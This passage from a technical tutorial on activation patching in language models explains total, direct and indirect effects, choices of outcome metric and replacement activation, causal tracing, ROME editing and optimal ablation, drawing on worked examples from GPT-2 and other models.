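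Overwriting the whole stream after the last layer has a large effect simply because that stream fully determines the next-token probabilities. The patched run therefore reproduces the prediction made without the instruction, whatever the last layer does. On prompts where the model obeyed, Rana's patch at layer 27, the last layer, raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, the largest change in the experiment. That change measures the effect of the whole instruction and is no evidence about what layer 27 does. Patches to single attention outputs, which don't have this problem, changed the probability by at most 0.10.

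### Noising and denoising

The clean prompt need not be the context. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising, which puts a corrupted value into the clean run, from denoising, which puts a clean value into the corrupted run. Each is a total effect of the same node, in a different context and with start and end values exchanged:

$$\text{noising:}\quad Y(1 \mid do(A = a(0))) - Y(1) = 3 - 4 = -1$$

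$$\text{denoising:}\quad Y(0 \mid do(A = a(1))) - Y(0) = 4 - 0 = +4$$

In the denoising run, $B = \max(0, 0 - 4) = 0$, so $A$ alone restores the full clean outcome. The two numbers differ in size because $B$ depends on both $A$ and the prompt. A total effect should therefore be stated with its context.

Many papers divide the effect by the difference between the two unpatched outcomes. Here that difference is 4, so denoising $A$ restores all of it and noising $A$ removes a quarter. This fraction makes effects comparable across prompts, but it becomes unstable when the two outcomes are nearly equal. It can also be below 0 or above 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values off bar charts, reports the fraction without clipping it.

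### Choosing the outcome

The definition does not specify $Y$, and the choice of $Y$ can change which nodes look important. Suppose a model's vocabulary has only three tokens, with clean logits of 4 for "baseball", 2 for "football" and 0 for "cricket". Patching a node $R$ lowers the "baseball" logit by 1, while patching a node $S$ lowers the "baseball" and "football" logits by 3 each. In the table, $\pi_i$ is the logit of "baseball" and $\pi_j$ is the logit of "football".

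| Outcome | Definition | Clean value | Effect of patching $R$ | Effect of patching $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred logit | $\pi_i$ minus the mean logit | 2 | −0.67 | −1.00 |
| Logit difference | $\pi_i - \pi_j$ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Log probability | $\ln P(i)$ | −0.14 | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Probability | $P(i)$ | 0.87 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | $\sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v) \ln \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}$ | 0 | +0.07 | +0.22 |

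$R$ has an effect on the logit difference and $S$ has none, but $S$ has the larger effect on every other measure. Both rankings are valid, because $S$ helps make these two sports more likely than the alternative, while $R$ helps determine which of the two the model outputs. The experimenter has to decide which of these behaviours to study.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for this reason. In the indirect object task, a head that raises the logits of all names equally is useful to the model but doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John. Subtracting one name's logit from the other's cancels that head's effect. Logits also suit a network that adds its components' outputs together. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed.

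When the correct answer's probability is already near 0, changes in probability can hide the effect of a component that lowers it further. Zhang and Nanda denoised the heads of GPT-2 Small one at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Two heads in this model, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), are known to work against the correct name. In the corrupted run, however, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which fell short of the −0.027 threshold, although it was easy to detect using the logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability in the corrupted run fell to 0.0005, and neither head could be detected from the change in probability. Noising has the opposite problem when the clean probability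 is close to 1, because a patch that helps the correct answer can barely raise its probability.

The choice of metric also affects where in the prompt the effects appear. Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". For the same patches, the effects at the last token of the subject added up to 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. The evidence that the model looks up facts at the last subject token is therefore much weaker under logit difference.

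The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises whether the correct answer's logit goes up or the wrong answer's goes down. In a corrupted run the wrong answer usually has a high logit, so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its predictions will look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

A raw logit can change when the prediction does not, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. Centring removes such shifts by subtracting the mean logit over the vocabulary. Lieberum and colleagues, who studied multiple-choice questions, subtracted the mean over the four answer letters instead. This isolates the choice among A, B, C and D, but it misses nodes that make the model answer with a letter at all.

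KL divergence covers the whole output distribution and doesn't require choosing tokens. It is zero in the unpatched clean run and can't be negative, so under noising every total effect is zero or positive, and its sign doesn't show whether a node supports or opposes the answer. Accuracy is the crudest option because it doesn't change until a patch pushes the answer over the threshold, and the whole change is then attributed to that patch.

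Calculating an outcome takes little compute compared with the forward pass, so it makes sense to save the relevant logits from each patched run and compare several measures afterwards. Heimersheim and Nanda do this, and trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

### Answers of several tokens

An answer such as a number on a chart or a person's full name may take several tokens, and two answers may start with the same token. There are two ways to extend the outcome beyond the next token.

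With a fixed continuation, the experimenter appends a given answer $a_1, \dots, a_T$ to the prompt and adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens:

$$S_x(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* scores the original and counterfactual answers this way in each run and uses the difference, which is a logit difference for whole sequences. The graph stays deterministic, and the derivation above still holds. Summing over tokens penalises longer answers, so candidates of different lengths need a per-token average instead. However, the patched model may be scoring text it would never have generated.

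With a sampled continuation, the model writes its own answer. Each sampled token is then a new variable in the graph. It depends on the logits and on a random draw, and everything at later positions depends on it. If $\varepsilon$ stands for all the random draws, a single pair of runs no longer gives the total effect, which becomes a difference of averages:

$$TE = E_\varepsilon\big[Y(x, \varepsilon \mid do(A = \tilde a))\big] - E_\varepsilon\big[Y(x, \varepsilon)\big]$$

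The averages need many samples. If an answer is right half the time, the standard error of its rate over 20 samples is 0.11, and the standard error of the difference between two such rates is 0.16. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines how Qwen3 models complete rhyming couplets, using five pairs of prompts and 20 continuations for each. In one pair, the first line ends in "grief" and its corrupted version in "pain". After a patch from the corrupted prompt, the model continued the "grief" line with "as though the sky had lost its rain". The paper's intervals are wide. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the score for patching at the last word peaked at 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.72.

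Sampling also complicates the notation for values, because a value depends on the tokens sampled so far as well as the prompt. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches between two runs of the same prompt, one correct and one incorrect. An incorrect run can become correct by chance when the model generates it again, so the paper measures how often unpatched samples are correct and uses that rate as the baseline.

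Greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, avoids random draws but makes the outcome unstable, because one changed token can change everything that follows. The experimenter must also decide when to apply the patch. A model first processes the whole prompt and then generates tokens one at a time, and a patch left active during generation would write the saved prompt values into every new token. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) therefore patches only the pass over the prompt.

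### "Total effect" and "indirect effect"

Many papers call the quantity defined above an indirect effect, and some use "total effect" for something else. This terminology comes from mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the aspirin mediates part of the drug's effect on their health. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) brought this method to language models, with a change to the prompt as the treatment and neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

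The study measures gender bias in GPT-2. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the outcome is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she":

$$y(u) = \frac{P(\text{he} \mid u)}{P(\text{she} \mid u)}$$

The treatment replaces "nurse" with "man". With $y_{\text{null}}$ for the outcome on the original prompt, $y_{\text{man}}$ for the outcome on the edited one and $z$ for the mediator, Vig and colleagues define three effects on a prompt and average each over many prompts:

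$$\text{total effect} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{null}}} - 1$$

$$\text{natural direct effect} = \frac{y_{\text{man},\, z_{\text{null}}}}{y_{\text{null}}} - 1$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = \frac{y_{\text{null},\, z_{\text{man}}}}{y_{\text{null}}} - 1$$

The total effect is the result of editing the prompt and letting the mediator change with it. The direct effect is the result of editing the prompt while holding the mediator at its original value. The indirect effect is the result of keeping the original prompt but giving the mediator the value it would take on the edited one. Each effect is measured as a proportional change in a ratio of output probabilities. In the nurse example, the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" rises from about 0.14 to 13.1, so the total effect is $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. The logit difference between "he" and "she" rises by $\ln(13.1/0.14)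 \approx 4.5$.

The numerator of the indirect effect, $y_{\text{null},\, z_{\text{man}}}$, is the outcome of a patched run, which McGrath and colleagues write as $Y(x \mid do(Z = z(x')))$. Apart from the division, **the prompt's natural indirect effect through a node is the node's total effect**. The effect is called "indirect" when the prompt is the cause, because it passes through the node, and "total" when the node is the cause, because it includes every path from the node to the output. Some papers report the drop in the outcome instead of the change, so the sign can differ.

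*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) uses terms from mediation analysis, with the corrupted prompt as the context. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) also uses the term "indirect effect", even where it sets a feature to zero without using a second prompt.

| Source | Patched outcome minus ordinary outcome | Effect of changing the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Total effect | No separate name |
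| Kramár and colleagues | Intervention effect | No separate name |
| Vig and colleagues | Natural indirect effect, as a proportion | Total effect, as a proportion |
| *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* | Indirect effect | Total effect |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Indirect effect | No separate name |

"Prompt effect" is a clearer name for the last column. In the small model, changing the prompt from clean to corrupted has a prompt effect of $0 - 4 = -4$, of which $-1$ is the indirect effect through $A$. The natural direct effect is zero, because the outcome stays at 4 when the prompt changes and $A$ is held at 4, so it does not account for the remaining $-3$.

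In a nonlinear model, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. According to Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the indirect effect is $-1$, and changing the input from corrupted to clean with $A$ held at 0 raises the outcome from 0 to 3, so the total effect is $-1 - 3 = -4$.

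In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects through attention heads roughly added up to the prompt effect. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", swapped "she" for "he", and overwrote the attention weights of selected heads. Their main result was that 10 heads in GPT-2 Small were enough to match the effect of overwriting all 144. Most of the effect came from the middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so a well-chosen few could match the full set.

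The neuron experiment gave a different result. Overwriting every neuron at the word "nurse" must reproduce the prompt effect, for the same reason as in the embedding check, and in GPT-2 Small both effects were 112.3. But the effects of overwriting the neurons one at a time added up to only 4.0. Even a complete and accurate table of single-neuron total effects would therefore have accounted for less than 4% of the neurons' combined effect.

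## Choosing the replacement activation

A node's total effect depends on the value that replaces its original activation, so anyone who reports that a node matters should also report the replacement value.

### Five kinds of replacement

Ablation replaces a node's value to remove the information it carries. The table gives the usual methods for a node $Z$ on prompt $x$. Here $P$ is a distribution of prompts, such as a dataset for one task, and $\pi(x)$ is a second prompt that differs from $x$ in a chosen respect. The first four formulas come from McGrath and colleagues, and the last from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). The right-hand column shows the effect of $A$ on the clean prompt when $P$ yields clean and corrupted prompts equally often.

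| Method | Replacement | Effect of $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | −1 |
| Mean ablation | $E_{x' \sim P}[z(x')]$ | −1 |
| Noise ablation | $z(x + \varepsilon)$, with $\varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | Depends on $\sigma$ |
| Resample ablation | $z(x')$ with $x' \sim P$, averaging the effects | −0.5 |
| Matched counterfactual prompt | $z(\pi(x))$ | −1 |

Zero ablation measures the effect of removing a node's output entirely. It needs no second prompt, but zero has no special meaning for most nodes. A node may output the same large vector on every prompt, and later layers may rely on it. Zero ablation detects such a node, but mean, resample and matched replacements don't, because they put the same vector back.

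Mean ablation measures what the node contributes beyond its average value on the task. Resample ablation measures how much the outcome changes, on average, when the node's value is replaced with its value from another prompt. Using a matched prompt narrows this to the effect of one specific difference, such as a change of landmark.

Noise ablation takes the node's value from a run with random numbers added to the token embeddings. It measures how well the model performs when the node's value is computed from a degraded version of the input. If noise changes $u$ from 1 to either 1.5 or 0.5 in the small model, $A$ becomes 6 or 2, and the effects are +2 and −1, which average to +0.5. The average is positive because of the value 6, which $A$ never takes on a real prompt.

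### Why mean and resample ablation differ

Mean ablation averages the activations and then intervenes once. Resample ablation intervenes many times and averages the effects. On the clean prompt, where the outcome is $\max(a, 3)$ when $A$ is set to $a$, this gives

$$\text{mean:}\quad \max(2, 3) - 4 = -1$$

$$\text{resample:}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\max(4, 3) - 4) + (\max(0, 3) - 4)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 1) = -0.5$$

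The average outcome would equal the outcome at the average value of $A$ if the outcome were a linear function of $A$. Here the outcome stays at 3 until $A$ exceeds 3 and then rises, so the average outcome is higher.

Half of the resampled values have no effect because they are 4, the value $A$ already holds. Drawing only from corrupted prompts would give an effect of −1. In a real dataset, prompts that share the context's answer can dilute a resampled effect in the same way, so the experimenter has to decide whether to exclude them. Each draw in the small model gives an effect of 0 or −1, so an average over 15 draws has a standard error of about 0.13.

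The mean has a different weakness. $A$ is never 2 on either prompt, and in a real network the average of the vectors for many sports may not resemble the vector for any sport. McGrath and colleagues consider resample ablation the most principled of the first four methods because every replacement is a value that the node does take on some prompt. (It can still clash with the rest of the run, which needs a separate check.)

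### Matched prompts define the task

Patching has no effect on a node whose value is the same on both prompts, so the second prompt determines which parts of the computation the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds nodes that distinguish the two people, but misses nodes that respond to political leaders in general or that make the answer a country, even if the model cannot answer without them.

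One clean prompt can be used in several experiments. For "The Colosseum is in", a second prompt about the Louvre isolates the landmark, and an Italian translation isolates the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" isolates which attribute the model looks up.

Heimersheim and Nanda list similar variations for the indirect object task. Applied to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", they look like this:

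| Names in the second prompt | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Who the people are | Which of the two places holds the answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer and its place | The first clause |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer | The answer's place |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether a name repeats | The first clause |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | The names and whether one repeats | The sentence around the names |

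Some researchers recommend making small changes to the prompt when exploring, because these show which details of the prompt affect each node. To confirm a finished circuit, the prompts should vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Taking replacement activations from two different prompts can also show which inputs each part of a circuit depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. If the second prompt replaces only "Peace" with a random word, the head's output stays the same, so patching the head has no effect, but patching the neuron does. If it replaces only "Nobel", both outputs change, so patching either one has an effect.

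An experiment can find or miss the main components depending on which words are changed. GPT-2 Small has three name mover heads, which copy the answer to the end of the sentence. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and patched one head at a time, they detected one of the three. They detected all three with almost every combination of method and metric when they instead changed both names in the first clause.

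*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek et al., 2026) uses matched prompts to study what models do when code conflicts with its comments or names. The prompts come in 45 sets of three short Python programs. In the first program, the code does what its comments and names suggest. The second changes a comment or name, for example from "even" to "odd", and the third changes the code, for example from 0 to 1. Each change keeps the token count the same for all four models tested, so token positions match across the set.

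When the models predicted a program's output, patching the residual stream had an effect first at the changed words, then at a few intermediate tokens, and in late layers at the final position. The architecture guarantees the late effect at the final position, because the residual stream there determines the next token. All three programs are Python, so the design cannot be used to learn how the models read Python in general.

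Replacement activations from a closely matched input can leave much of the model's behaviour in place. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) studied a transformer that writes formulas to fit numerical data. On formulas containing a sine, they overwrote all the attention heads and MLPs under study. When they used average activations from 1,000 training formulas, sine was never among the model's top three predictions. When they used activations from matching formulas with a cosine in place of the sine, sine was among the top three 70% of the time.

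They found mean ablation the most reliable method for isolating circuits in this model. However, one of their tests requires the prediction to collapse when the circuit is ablated, which a cosine replacement can hardly achieve, so the result does not show that mean ablation is better for other questions. Their "resample patching" averages the activations of several altered formulas before intervening, so it is a form of mean ablation in the terms used here. Because names are so inconsistent, checking how a method computes the replacement is safer than relying on its name.

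### Causal tracing

The best-known experiment with noise is causal tracing, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced in 2022. The aim was to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. The method takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the experimenter saves every intermediate state.
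2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of token embeddings.
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter overwrites one state with its clean value and lets everything after it recompute.

With $Y$ for the probability of "Seattle", the effect of a node $Z$ is

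$$Y(x + \varepsilon \mid do(Z = z(x))) - Y(x + \varepsilon)$$

This is denoising, with noisy embeddings in place of a corrupted prompt. Noise ablation is the reverse.

Across 1,000 facts that the model knew, noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject raised it by up to 8.7 percentage points, with the largest gain at layer 15. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt was also effective, but any model must have computed its answer by that point.

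Restoring a single MLP or attention output had almost no effect, so the researchers restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. This difference between layers did not appear when they held the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead. The researchers concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject and output facts about it.

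The pattern holds on average but not for every prompt. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the effective states were at "Mitsubishi" rather than at the last token. The size of the noise also matters. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings barely affected the answer, which left little to restore.

To test their conclusion, the researchers developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer. After the edit, the layer's output for the vector representing the Space Needle leads the model to a new answer, such as "Paris". Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over to rephrased prompts best around layer 18. The researchers took this agreement with causal tracing as evidence that they had found where the facts were stored.

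### Noise compared with token swaps

Zhang and Nanda traced facts in the same model with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted each subject once with noise and once by swapping in another subject of equal length, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLP effects around layer 16, where swapping produced hardly any. The peak was two to five times as high under noise as under swapping, depending on how many layers they restored together.

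Restoring several layers together also raises the peak. Under noise, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak from restoring adjacent MLP layers jointly was higher than the peak from summing their separate effects, by a factor of 1.40 for windows of three layers, 1.75 for five and 1.59 for ten. A peak from a window therefore measures the layers' combined effect and does not show that any one of them stores the fact.

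Noise may also damage the mechanism that the experimenter wants to study. In the indirect object task, the name movers of GPT-2 Small put 58% of their attention on the correct name in clean runs. After a swap, they attended to the new correct name in the same way. After noise, they put 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the value vectors of an earlier group of heads that direct the name movers recovered the whole logit difference after a swap but only about half after noise.

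Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible and noise where no substitute of the right length exists.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between tracing and editing for individual facts rather than on average. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability they recovered by restoring each layer's activations, and how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer.

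If tracing located the stored fact, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Across all facts and layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

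ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same with other measures of success, and with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact. In those experiments the choice of layer explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most clearly linked to editing success when they trained the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt, the task most like causal tracing.

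Average results had hidden this mismatch because tracing effects and edit success both tend to be high in the early and middle layers. But a fact whose tracing effect peaks elsewhere is just as easy to edit in those layers. Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things. Tracing shows which states carry a fact during a forward pass, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the edited layer had stored the fact.

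A study from June 2026 suggests why. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can state a fact about it. They used 2,000 prompts for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search has two steps:

1. Find the earliest layer after which the subject needs no more processing. To test a layer, the experimenter copies the subject's state after it into all higher layers and checks that the answer is still "German".
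2. Working up from the embeddings, skip as many layers as possible. Skipped layers receive the subject's state from a matched prompt about Bill Gates, and the state computed so far goes straight to the next layer that is kept.

On average, processing was complete after layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen. Most facts needed several layers, and these were not always adjacent. The search skipped at least one layer for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen.

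When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue to the top of the network, it found a different working set of layers for 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended later, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. If a fact depends on several transformations, and more than one sequence of layers can carry them out, an edit can succeed at any necessary stage. Hochman and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found, but did not test it by editing weights. It is also unclear whether the models use the alternative layers in ordinary runs.

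Their results also depend on the replacement. When skipped layers received the most recent state from the kept layers instead of the Bill Gates state, the number of layers needed hardly changed, but the alternative sets in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The model may have to compute the answer earlier when the replacement contains conflicting information about Gates.

### Optimal ablation

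Matched prompts are hard to write for many behaviours, and a poor replacement can itself harm performance. Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can cause harm. It can remove information about the prompt that later nodes need (deletion), and it can insert information that is wrong or inconsistent with the rest of the run (spoofing). A measure of the node's importance should include only the harm from deletion.

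Their solution, optimal ablation, replaces the node with the constant that does the least harm. For a loss $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far the ablated model's output is from the ordinary one,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = E_{x \sim P}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(Y(x \mid do(A = a)),\ Y(x)\big)\Big]$$

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower expected loss than $a^*$. If such a replacement $\tilde a$ is random, its expected loss $E[g(\tilde a)]$ is an average of values of $g$, so it cannot be lower than the minimum, $g(a^*)$. Zero, mean and resample ablation all use replacements that are independent of the prompt. Since $a^*$ carries no more information about the prompt than these replacements do, any extra loss they cause comes from spoofing.

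In the small model, with squared error as the loss:

| Replacement for $A$ | Loss on clean prompt | Loss on corrupted prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 (mean ablation) | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0 or 4 at random (resample ablation) | 0.5 | 8 | 4.25 |

Here, 0 and any negative number are optimal constants because they achieve the lowest possible loss, 0.5. The mean does no more harm than 0 on the clean prompt, but it raises the outcome on the corrupted prompt from 0 to 2. This is spoofing, because the mean moves the outcome towards its clean value when nothing in the corrupted prompt justifies the change.

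Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small in the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resample ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. By this measure, spoofing accounted for most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

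For circuits of 1,000 edges, replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants also gave 32% less loss than using activations from matched prompts, 62% less than using means and 88% less than resampling. A circuit that looks incomplete under resample ablation may therefore contain most of what the task needs.

Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noisy subject embeddings. The trained constant separated important layers from unimportant ones more sharply. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt recovered 43% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20% under noise. Restoring windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered only 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% under noise.

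The best constant has no closed-form expression, so the experimenter has to find it by gradient descent for each node and task. When several nodes are ablated together, the best constants depend on which nodes are in the set. This rules out search methods that test one candidate circuit after another, although Li and Janson were able to train the constants and the choice of circuit together.

The constant may also be a value that the node never takes on a real prompt. Because the constant is fitted to the task, it can supply information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a name. The measured effect then leaves out the node's own role in supplying that information. The loss measures how much the model's performance depends on the node's information but not what that information is, which a matched prompt can help to show.

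### Which replacement to use

| Question | Replacement | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which nodes carry one particular difference, such as Colosseum or Louvre? | Value from a matched prompt | Nodes that treat both prompts alike show no effect |
| How much does the outcome depend on this prompt's value instead of another's? | Resampled values, with effects averaged | Needs many draws, and similar prompts dilute the effect |
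| Which nodes deserve a closer look when there are no matched prompts? | Mean over the task | The mean may resemble no real value |
| How well could the model do the task without the node's information? | Optimal constant | Needs training for each node and task |
| Do later nodes rely on anything the node outputs, even a constant? | Zero | An unfamiliar value may cause the damage |
| Where can a clean state restore a subject that has no substitute of equal length? | Clean value, in a run with a noisy subject | Results depend on the size of the noise |

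## Direct effects, indirect effects and self-repair

In the small model, the total effect of $A$ is only −1, although $A$ supplies the whole clean outcome of 4. We can explain the gap by splitting the total effect into a part that goes straight from the node to the output and a part that passes through other nodes.

### Splitting the total effect

The direct effect of a node is the change in the outcome when the experimenter overwrites it and holds all other nodes at their original values. The indirect effect is the change when the experimenter leaves the node alone but gives the downstream nodes the values they would take if it had changed. Let $m$ stand for the downstream values in the ordinary run on prompt $x$, and $m'$ for their values on the same prompt after $do(A = a')$. Then

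$$DE = Y(x \mid do(A = a',\ M = m)) - Y(x)$$

$$IE = Y(x \mid do(A = a(x),\ M = m')) - Y(x)$$

In the small model, $B$ is the only downstream node, with $m = 0$ and $m' = 3$. Changing $A$ from 4 to 0 on the clean prompt gives

$$DE = (0 + 0) - 4 = -4$$

$$IE = (4 + 3) - 4 = +3$$

$$TE = (0 + 3) - 4 = -1$$

Effects of opposite sign also occur in medicine. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* uses the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis directly but also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis. The pill's total effect could be small even if its direct effect is large.

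The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because $Y$ is a sum. For a general outcome $Y = g(A, M)$, the difference is

$$TE - DE - IE = g(a', m') - g(a', m) - g(a, m') + g(a, m)$$

which is zero whenever $g$ is a function of $A$ plus a function of $M$. Suppose instead that the outcome cannot exceed 5, so $Y = \min(5, A + B)$. The direct effect is still −4 and the total effect still −1, but the indirect effect shrinks to $5 - 4 = +1$, and the two parts add up to −3. In a transformer, the final normalisation breaks additivity because it divides the whole sum by a factor that depends on every term. Measuring a probability instead of a logit breaks it too.

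When the direct and indirect effects do not sum to the total effect, the share that counts as indirect can depend on the direction of the change. *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) illustrates this with smoking, blood pressure and heart disease. In one of its models, blood pressure equals the amount smoked, and disease equals the product of the two. Increasing smoking from 0 to 1 raises disease by 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero because changing only one factor leaves the product at zero. Reducing smoking from 1 to 0 lowers disease by 1, and the direct and indirect effects are both −1. Pearl's exact decomposition has to include the interaction in either the direct or the indirect part, so it counts the increase as entirely indirect and the decrease as entirely direct.

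McGrath and colleagues describe the indirect effect in words as whatever reaches the output by paths other than the direct one, but their printed formula takes the downstream values from the alternative prompt. In the small model, $u$ and $A$ are both zero on that prompt, so $B$ has nothing to compensate for and its value is $b(0) = 0$. The formula then gives $(4 + 0) - 4 = 0$ instead of +3. Pearl's definition keeps the context fixed, so an untreated patient gets the aspirin that the same patient would have taken under treatment. The printed formula is more like giving the patient the dose another patient took. The mistake does not affect the experiments, which measure downstream responses on the original prompt.

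To hold all other nodes fixed when measuring a direct effect, the experimenter freezes the other attention and MLP outputs and lets the residual stream recompute as the sum of all the outputs. Freezing the stream itself would make every direct effect zero, because the stream carries a node's output to the logits.

The direct effect also depends on the values at which the other nodes are frozen. Pearl distinguishes the natural direct effect, which holds the other variables at the values they would have had without the treatment, from the controlled direct effect, which holds them at chosen values. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the treatment helps only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect can be large when the patient is made to take aspirin either way. An experimenter who sets all other nodes to their averages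 measures a controlled direct effect.

### Reading the direct effect from one run

The direct effect on a logit does not require a patched run. The final stream at position $t$ is the embedding plus all attention and MLP outputs there, so the logits are

$$\pi_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(z_t^0 + \sum_{j=1}^{L} \big(a_t^j + m_t^j\big)\Big)\, G\, W_U$$

where $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the final stream and $G$ is the diagonal matrix of learned gains. Suppose the experimenter replaces $a_t^l$ with $\tilde a_t^l$, holds all the other outputs and freezes $\sigma$ at its clean value. Every other term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves, for token $i$,

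$$DE = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big[(\tilde a_t^l - a_t^l)\, G\, W_U\big]_i$$

Unembedding a node, also called direct logit attribution, means passing its output alone through the frozen normalisation and the unembedding matrix. The direct effect is the unembedded replacement minus the unembedded original. Under zero ablation the replacement contributes nothing, so the direct effect is the node's original contribution to the logit with its sign reversed. This is usually approximately true under resample ablation too, because an activation from an unrelated prompt rarely promotes the same token. One clean run gives this contribution for every node at the position, whereas total effects require a patched run for each node.

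The derivation works only for nodes at the position where the experimenter reads the logits. An output at an earlier position is not a term in the final position's sum and can affect it only through a later attention output, which the definition of a direct effect holds fixed. A node at an earlier position therefore has exactly zero direct effect on the final prediction, however much the prediction depends on it.

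### Edges and path patching

In a transformer, the input to a later node is the sum of earlier outputs, so an experimenter can intervene on a single edge by adding the difference $a(x') - a(x)$ only to the receiving node's input. In the small model, changing only the edge from $A$ to $Y$ gives −4, and changing only the edge from $A$ to $B$ gives +3.

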